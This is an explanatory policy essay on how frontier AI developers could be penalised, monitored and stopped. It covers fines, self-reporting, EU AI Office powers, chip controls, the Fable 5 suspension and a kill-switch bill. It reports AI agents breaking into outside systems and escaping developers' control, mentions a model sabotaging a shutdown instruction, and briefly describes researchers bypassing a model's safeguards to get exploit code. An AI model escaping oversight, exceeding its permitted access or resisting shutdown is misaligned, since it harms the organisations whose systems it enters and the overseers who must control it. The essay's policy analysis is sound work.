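A fine can only take what a company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed how this weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. For $5 billion, the company could cut the chance to 0.1%, which would reduce the damage by $18 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than $200 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own losses by only $1.8 billion on average, and the company doesn't pay for it. Doubling the legal damages wouldn't change the decision, because the company already stands to lose everything. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no court able to collect the damages.

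The bills in Congress use one term for harms of very different sizes. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, sets the same threshold for catastrophic risk as the Illinois bill, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). A large company could pay for an accident at the bottom of that range, but the definition has no upper limit.

A fine for skipping a required test avoids much of this problem, because it only has to outweigh the gain from skipping the test, not the harm that might follow. If the gain is $500 million and the company has a 50% chance of being fined, a fine just over $1 billion is enough, and the company can afford it even if the possible damage is $2 trillion. But this only works for precautions that the body knows to require. If only the company's engineers have noticed a danger, the fine doesn't apply, and the company's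 own incentive to be careful is too weak.

Required insurance could strengthen that incentive, because an insurer that had to pay would want to know about the danger. American law already does something like this for nuclear power, requiring each plant site to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Because the operators pay for one another's mistakes, they have a financial reason to want strict inspections by INPO, the industry's own inspector. Above $16 billion they owe nothing more, and Congress would have to decide who pays, so the scheme only raises the point at which their financial incentive ends. An AI pool would have the same kind of limit and far fewer members.

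Penalties could also target people instead of companies. A director can't pay $2 trillion either, but most directors would do a lot to stay out of prison. The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and didn't take reasonable safeguards against it. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly or face prison, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. RAISE Act 2.0 would have a senior officer certify the company's filings, which would make it hard for that officer to claim later not to have read them.

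American company law has worked this way since 2002, when Congress set a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under that law. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Prosecutors have to prove what an executive knew, so p may be small even though the penalty is severe.

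A company could also lose its right to operate. Under a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a company building advanced AI would need a federal charter. If it broke the rules, it could lose the charter and have to hand over its technology to be destroyed, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Some violations would also carry up to 20 years in prison, and the bill was unlikely to pass when it was introduced, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. A company without a charter would lose all its future business, so this penalty grows with the company. But the company must believe that the government would impose it. Hospitals, banks and ministries would lose a service they depend on, and they'd ask the government to relent. A temporary ban on releasing new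 models would be less drastic and easier to believe. In the example, a 60-day ban would cancel the gain from skipping a 60-day test.

### When companies stop looking

A bigger penalty also gives a company more reason to hide a violation. If the company has a one in four chance of a $1.5 billion fine, making sure nobody finds out would save it $375 million on average. If the fine were $6 billion and the odds were the same, it would save $1.5 billion on average.

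A company can hide a violation by keeping its logs for a week instead of a year. It can also have its lawyers run every internal investigation so that the findings are legally privileged. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, for example, can't see privileged material. A company can also avoid running a test that might give bad news. The Hawley–Murphy bill partly addresses this last tactic, since a developer that never tested its agent might still have had "reason to know" that it could hack. But a prosecutor could prove knowledge much more easily if the developer had run the test and kept the results, so the bill still gives a cautious lawyer some reason to advise against testing.

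It's hard to say how much companies already conceal, because nobody can count the incidents they have kept to themselves. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups claimed that AI companies "have not been fully transparent" about unreleased models that escaped their control. These groups aren't neutral, since they are campaigning for stricter rules.

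In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed that an offender who confesses should pay slightly less than they would expect to lose by keeping quiet. In the example, a company that keeps quiet expects to lose $375 million, so it does better by confessing if a confession costs $370 million. The fine deters almost as well because the company still expects to pay nearly as much for the violation. The body saves the cost of investigating and hears about the problem while there may still be time to fix it.

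The discount for confessing can be too small or too large. If a company that confesses must still pay the full $1.5 billion, it will keep quiet. If it pays nothing, it can skip the test, release the model, confess the next day and keep the profit. Leniency also can't replace auditors, because the right discount depends on how good the audits are. When the chance of discovery is only 2%, a company that keeps quiet pays $30 million on average, so the fine for confessing has to be even lower, and a fine that small deters almost nothing.

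The theory assumes that the company knows what it has done. An AI company may have to search millions of lines of logs to learn that one of its agents broke into something, and a $370 million fine for what it finds gives it a reason not to search. A company that finds and reports a genuine accident should probably pay much less than one that reports a test it deliberately skipped, because a company has to choose to look for accidents but already knows which tests it skipped.

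Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived most of the fine for companies that find, report and promptly correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if inspectors had recently visited or the agency had singled them out for attention. This is what the theory predicts, though facilities that attract inspectors also tend to have more violations to report.

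### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has gone further than discounts. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood how low they could safely fly and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

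The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report such mistakes, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which doesn't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller describes what went wrong. NASA's staff remove the names and send the reporter a dated slip as proof of the report. The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

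The FAA may still learn of the mistake another way, such as from radar. The pilot can then produce the slip to escape a fine or suspension, but only if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot sent the report within ten days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

NASA has received well over a million reports, so a promise of limited immunity can persuade people to talk. It's less clear how many lives the reports have saved, because aircraft also got better engines and ground-warning devices over the decades when flying became much safer. Pilots also have an unusual reason to report, since they could die from a hazard that nobody else has mentioned, while an AI company that tells its rivals how its safeguards failed mostly helps those rivals.

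Airlines are a closer match for AI companies than pilots are, and leniency toward airlines has a more troubled record. An airline can usually avoid a fine if it reports its own violation to the FAA, stops it immediately and fixes the cause. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 of its planes. It kept flying them for more than a week afterward, and an FAA supervisor knew. Six of the planes had cracks. After two FAA inspectors told Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had repeatedly accepted reports of this kind from Southwest without making sure that the airline had fixed the underlying problem.

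### The Medicare portal and the case for immunity

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report about it only in September. Those dates don't establish when OpenAI found out. If it knew in June, it left the government uninformed for about three months. If it found out in September, a reporting rule would have changed nothing, because the failure was that nobody had noticed what the agent did.

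Warner's bill would make developers report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for imminent threats to national security. His July bill had only a voluntary reporting system, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). If OpenAI had known from mid-June and the 30-day rule had applied, a report in mid-September would have been about 62 days late. At $250,000 a day, the fine would be $15.5 million, which the company in the example earns in under eight hours by being early. The report would also go to an American board, which might not tell Australia. An international AI body could at least make sure that the country whose portal was involved found out.

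The case for immunity is that Australia needed the information quickly. A prompt report would have let officials close the gap, check what the agent had seen and warn other governments whose systems had the same weakness, none of which a fine two years later can do. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 already gives companies similar liability, privacy and antitrust protections when they share information about cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents, and the Great American AI Act would renew it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

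Critics can reply that immunity rewards companies for apologising well. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face that summer, and a company with immunity for every incident it reported could have a year of such break-ins without being penalised for any of them. According to MeriTalk, Hawley argues that companies shouldn't be able to describe their products as potentially out of control and still avoid responsibility for the harm. Schatz doubts that companies preparing enormous share sales will restrain themselves.

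If the body copied aviation's five-year rule and forgave only the first incident, a company that had used up its immunity would have a strong reason to hide the next one, which may be worse. Kaplow and Shavell's discount works better for these later incidents. The first accidental incident might cost nothing if the company reports it promptly. Later ones might cost $100 million with a prompt report, and $1.5 billion if the company hides them and the body finds out. The company would still choose to report as long as it thought the chance of discovery was above about 7%. The body would also have to check that the company had fixed the cause before forgiving anything, which the FAA failed to do with Southwest.

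Immunity for companies that report incidents should cover fines but not compensation. If an AI agent copied people's medical records, those people need to know and should be able to sue, so the company's report can't be as confidential as a pilot's safety report. This will make some companies more reluctant to report. The body has to let the people harmed know about the break-in, but it can keep secret how the safeguards failed, since that matters more to rivals and attackers than to patients.

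An international AI body could collect reports as NASA does, but it couldn't grant immunity on its own. Every country with a claim against the company would have to agree not to use the reports to punish it. Until they did, the body could offer only confidentiality, and a careful company would check whether a court could order the body to hand over its report.

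## What has the European Union's AI enforcement shown so far?

The AI Office is the nearest thing to a working international AI body. It is a department of the European Commission, the executive of the 27-state European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, while national regulators deal with most other AI systems. According to the Commission, the rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission can therefore fine an American company without the US government's consent.

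The EU already had a civil service, a court whose judgments its members accept, and a market that few companies want to lose. A global body would start with much less. If enforcement goes slowly in the EU, it would probably go more slowly at a new treaty agency, and success in the EU would be only weak evidence that a global agency would succeed too.

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies generally have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale before the duties began, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

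### From a question to a fine

The Act lets the Commission escalate its response from mild to severe. For example, if the Commission suspects that a developer's test of whether its model can help people make pathogens is too weak, it can begin by inviting the company to talk. If talking isn't enough, it has four formal powers.

In the European Commission's current edition of the Act, Article 91 lets the Commission start by demanding the documents that companies have to keep, such as test results, and any other information it needs to judge whether a company complies. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

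If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models. Either way, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out the details in July 2026. The Commission can demand the model weights, access to the computers that run the model, and everything the company's own employees can reach. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see which tests the evaluators run.

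On paper, this is better access than METR has at Anthropic, where it can't see the model's architecture. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and the company can object to them in writing. Before appointing them, the Commission has to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the past 12 months. That check would count against Faculty, whose parent company is Anthropic's business partner. It might also count against some of the best evaluators, since they learned the work under agreements with developers.

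Under Article 93, the Commission can then "request" measures, and a company that ignores the request risks a fine. It can ask the company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can ask the company to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

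Oddly, the first of these options leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can apparently order a company to write a copyright policy straight away, but has to evaluate the model before it can order a better pathogen test. Even without an evaluation, it could still fine the company for breaking Article 55.

A company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the matter. Otherwise, Article 94 gives the company the procedural rights in an older EU law on product checks. Among other things, the Commission must state its reasons and, unless the matter is urgent, give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting.

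The July regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening a case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A company might challenge this power in court, because the Commission based the regulation on two provisions about arranging evaluations and fining procedures, and neither mentions emergency orders.

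The Commission's last power is to fine the company under Article 101, if it can show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The fine can reach 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A large developer may gain more than 3% of its turnover by skipping a long test.

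Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for withholding information or refusing access as for breaking the safety rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) incorrectly gives a lower maximum of 1% for those two offences. The Commission has to consider how serious each offence was, so it can avoid the problem Stigler described by keeping the largest fines for companies that lie.

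Before it fines a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents behind the findings, though only its outside lawyers and experts may see most of the confidential ones. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts that period, but the Commission normally has to finish within ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

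### The code of practice

Article 55 requires companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't make clear how much is enough. To help companies judge this, independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice. The AI Office published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code.

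To sign the code, a senior executive only has to send in a form, and the company can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In return, the Commission mostly checks whether the company follows the code, and promises it "increased trust". The Commission also has to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, is still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models.

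The code doesn't provide a presumption of conformity, the legal term for an assumption that a company complies with the Act. Some accounts overstate the code's effect, including a copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which says regulators will assume that companies following the code comply. Under Articles 53 and 55, companies can rely on the code "to demonstrate compliance" until there is a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only meeting such a standard brings the presumption. Article 56 lets the Commission approve a code and make it generally valid across the EU, but doesn't attach a presumption to that approval. (The text of Articles 55 and 56 is from the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act.)

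The distinction matters if a company follows every step in the code and the Commission still thinks its pathogen test is too weak. A presumption would require the Commission to prove that the company had broken the law. Without one, the company can offer its record under the code as evidence, but the Commission can decide that it isn't enough. Still, the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company that had followed a code the Commission itself had judged adequate. The missing presumption will probably matter more to companies that have signed the code but follow it loosely.

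A signature also isn't an endorsement, because the Commission doesn't inspect a company before adding it to the list. xAI signed the safety chapter but failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index, while Meta came fourth and didn't sign. The index has weaknesses, but a recruit who took a signature as proof that a company is careful would be repeating the mistake investors made with Responsible Care. Unlike Responsible Care, the EU's code is backed by a regulator who can demand a signatory's records.

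### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked developers about safety, security, outside testing and how they monitor models that are already on sale. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. For those companies, enforcement escalated as designed, from informal talks to a binding request.

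The summer's incidents were a harder test. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models got into three outside organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent both companies requests. The office did so after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article.

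The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, gave Portuguese journalists a somewhat different account in November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, she said that the earlier requests had been about companies' general safety practices, and that the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents only on 6 November. The October requests may have mentioned the incidents without going into detail. If Virkkunen's dates are right, the Commission had held its powers for 96 days before it asked in detail about the industry's most prominent failures.

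It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen said she was asking because the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, even though both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Fining a company for withholding information can't produce information it doesn't have. AP reported at the end of July that the Commission also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but employees can't report a break-in that nobody at the company has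 noticed.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. Its sources were unnamed, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings could lead to a fine but would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law.

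In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission publicly used only the mildest of its four powers. It is hard to tell whether the requests changed what any company does. OpenAI and Anthropic both let in outside evaluators that autumn, but they had promised this in September, during a wider argument about the pace of AI development. Even without the Commission's requests, both companies would have known that break-ins looked bad.

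### The gap before release

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, this puts such models outside the Act altogether. On that reading, a company could lose control of an unreleased model during a test without breaking any of the EU's rules for model developers.

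There are also good arguments that the Act applies before a model's release. Article 55 makes companies assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. Companies also have to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

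The answer may also differ between models. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI can't easily argue that it was a prototype. A model that was never released is a harder case, because its developer could argue that Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose models and that an unreleased model isn't one by definition. On that reading, the risks of "development" would be only those of models that later reach the market. The Court of Justice might have to settle this, perhaps years after the incident.

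Even on the broader reading, the Act depends on a company wanting to sell in Europe. A developer could train a dangerous model in another country and use it only inside its own offices there. An international AI body would do better to apply its rules to the training of any model above some level of computing power or ability, because some of the worst accidents could happen before a model is ready to sell.

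### Staff, pay and American pressure

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Stan gives a similar figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement.

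The AI Office's 38-person safety team would average fewer than five people per company if it covered only eight developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI). METR alone has six people at Anthropic. The office also has to monitor Chinese developers, and some of its safety staff presumably write guidance instead of examining models.

The Commission has proposed 38 more staff. AP described the expansion as already under way, but Soares reports that it depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety and compliance teams have 72 people in total, so the extra 38 would bring them to only 110.

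Money for new posts won't help if the right people don't apply. The EU pays its staff on fixed civil-service scales, and even the Commission's president has a basic salary of less than half a million euros a year. The Commission can't match frontier developers' offers, so it has to recruit people who care about the work, want to live in Brussels or dislike the companies. Some of these people are excellent, but METR, other evaluators and the developers also want to hire them.

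The Commission also has to think about American retaliation. In July, it announced it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law that regulates large online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Bloomberg notes that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further.

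It isn't clear how much this has slowed the AI Office. The Commission went ahead with the Google fine despite years of American complaints, so it isn't easily deterred. If it does delay the new cases until January, the reason may be politics, or its lawyers may just need more time with replies that arrived in late November. But the threat could weaken enforcement even if the Commission ignores it. A company that expects Trump to protect it will think a fine less likely and spend less on avoiding one.

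### Dialogue or faster action

The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues with companies "a first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. It says they are meant to improve how companies assess and reduce risks. The Commission held these dialogues for a year before it could compel answers.

Private talks are a reasonable way for a small office to begin. It may learn more from an engineer explaining in a meeting why a test failed than from a letter in which a lawyer admits nothing. The Commission also needs to win its first cases, because a loss in court would show every developer where the law is weak. But because the talks are private, outsiders can't tell whether they made companies run better tests or only write better documents.

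Critics wanted the Commission to move sooner. Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged it in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Formal proceedings in December or January would fall just within those six months. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face break-in with "silence", although the Commission didn't yet have its enforcement powers.

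Christoph supports early action by citing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on harmful online content. The duties of large platforms under that law began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission act. He offers no measurements of this, and the X case is weak support for it, since the Commission took two years to fine the company €120 million, in December 2025. At the same pace, a case opened against OpenAI this winter would produce a fine around the end of 2028, by which time the company will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

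In November, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others sent an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its requests with every available enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about themselves, including their computing power use and test results.

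The second demand looks more urgent. A quick fine makes sense for a company that hasn't published a summary of its training data, because nobody can dispute that the summary is missing. For the break-ins, the Commission has relied mainly on the companies' reports and the press, and Virkkunen doubts that the companies always know what happened. Fining companies on that evidence might punish the one that had searched its logs most carefully.

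The Commission could gather its own evidence through an evaluation under Article 92. The Act allows one when information from companies is insufficient, and Virkkunen had already said something close to that in Lisbon. The replies of 24 November may have since filled the gaps. If they haven't, the Commission has grounds to examine the models, but it would need to have staff available.

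## Who could stop a model or a training run, and how?

If an evaluation found that a model was dangerous, a fine several years later would be little help. Someone would have to stop the model, and who could do that depends on what has to stop:

| What stops | Who can do it directly | What can keep going |
|---|---|---|
| A release | The developer | Use inside the company |
| Customer access | The developer, or a cloud provider that hosts the model | Use inside the company, and copies elsewhere |
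| Internal use | The developer | Copies elsewhere |
| A training run | The developer, or whoever owns the chips | Saved copies of the half-trained model |
| A data centre | Its owner, or a state that cuts off the power | The same work in another data centre |

The developer can usually stop a model or a training run by typing a command. If it refuses, a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft could switch off the servers it rents to the developer. But cloud providers often can't see what a customer is computing, so someone would have to tell them which servers to switch off. If the developer owns the data centre, only a state can force a stop, by sending in the police or ordering the electricity company to disconnect the building. Cutting the power also stops everything else running there, which might include a hospital's records system.

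Developers save copies of the unfinished model during a training run, so they lose little by stopping. But they can also restart from the last copy or use it as it is.

An international AI body would have to persuade one of these parties to act or get a state to order them to, and that order might apply only in a limited area. The European Commission, for instance, can have a model withdrawn only from the EU market.

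No order can recall model weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and is easy to copy. A government could make the large hosting sites delete the file, which would reduce ordinary use, but a criminal who already had a copy would keep it. Stopping a model is therefore much easier while the only copies are on servers the developer controls.

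### Controls built into chips

Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights still needs powerful chips to run the model, and far more to train a better one. Some proposals therefore call for chips that report their location or how they are being used, or that run only with permission.

Reporting a chip's location is the most mature of these. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place signals a chip and times how long the chip takes to return cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the proof arrives four milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer.

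Researchers have demonstrated this with Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia has its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The chips it covers are a small share of those in use, since Nvidia sells millions a year.

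In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require a way to determine where exported chips are, through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The chip industry's trade association had called the requirements potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

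The act would let officials find a smuggled chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating. If the licences expired every month, a regulator could stop a data centre remotely by declining to renew them. Nobody yet runs such a system at scale, and research on checking what a chip is computing without exposing its owner's secrets is at an early stage.

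Attackers could exploit a remote switch. Anyone who stole the keys for issuing licences could run chips without permission, and anyone who blocked renewals could disable a country's hospitals and banks. Countries may also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government can turn off. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chips had such a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that any of its chips did. The new controls would also have little effect on the millions of chips already in use unless their owners agreed to install updates.

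Developers can rent chips remotely, so knowing where the chips are isn't enough to control who uses them. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nvidia supports a law that would explicitly authorise such rules, which suggests that their present legal basis is open to challenge. The legal basis for the first compulsory suspension of a frontier model was also in doubt.

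### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and gave a small number of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone, including Americans.

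The order relied on export law. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time a government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

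Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cites. The first covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but Commerce applied it to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military uses it feared. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

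Even if those provisions cover the model, answering a user's question probably doesn't count as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but someone who uses Fable over the internet never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on enough of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. But Harvard Law Review points out that the department's rules don't treat potential access to technology as a release of it.

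Rozenshtein finds the legal authority more plausible, because an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters failed to catch such answers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, presumably because members thought existing law didn't cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

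The two sides also disagreed about the danger. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, claimed that the researchers' technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

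Anthropic benefits if people believe its account, but it named the models it used, so others could repeat the comparison. If Anthropic was right, the suspension achieved little, because an attacker could get the same help from models that were still on sale.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

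The department had made the decision with few checks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. Four members of Congress from both parties had asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether he had judged other models by the same standard, and what would persuade him to lift the order. The questions in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), would be a good checklist for an international body. If a regulator doesn't state the conditions for lifting an order, the company can't tell what to fix, and outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has some other motive. It was reasonable to suspect one here, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic.

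The order may have made other companies more cooperative. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that before the end of June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limited access to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau could limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the government's voluntary process. A company that knows this might well comply with a request it considers legally optional.

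### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill announced in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Homeland Security secretary could order developers to use this ability, for example if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if its unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

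The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The secretary could have a company disable one ability or reduce the model's computing power before ordering a full shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself and would have to preserve the weights and records so that investigators could find out what had gone wrong. Officials could then inspect its premises to check that it had complied.

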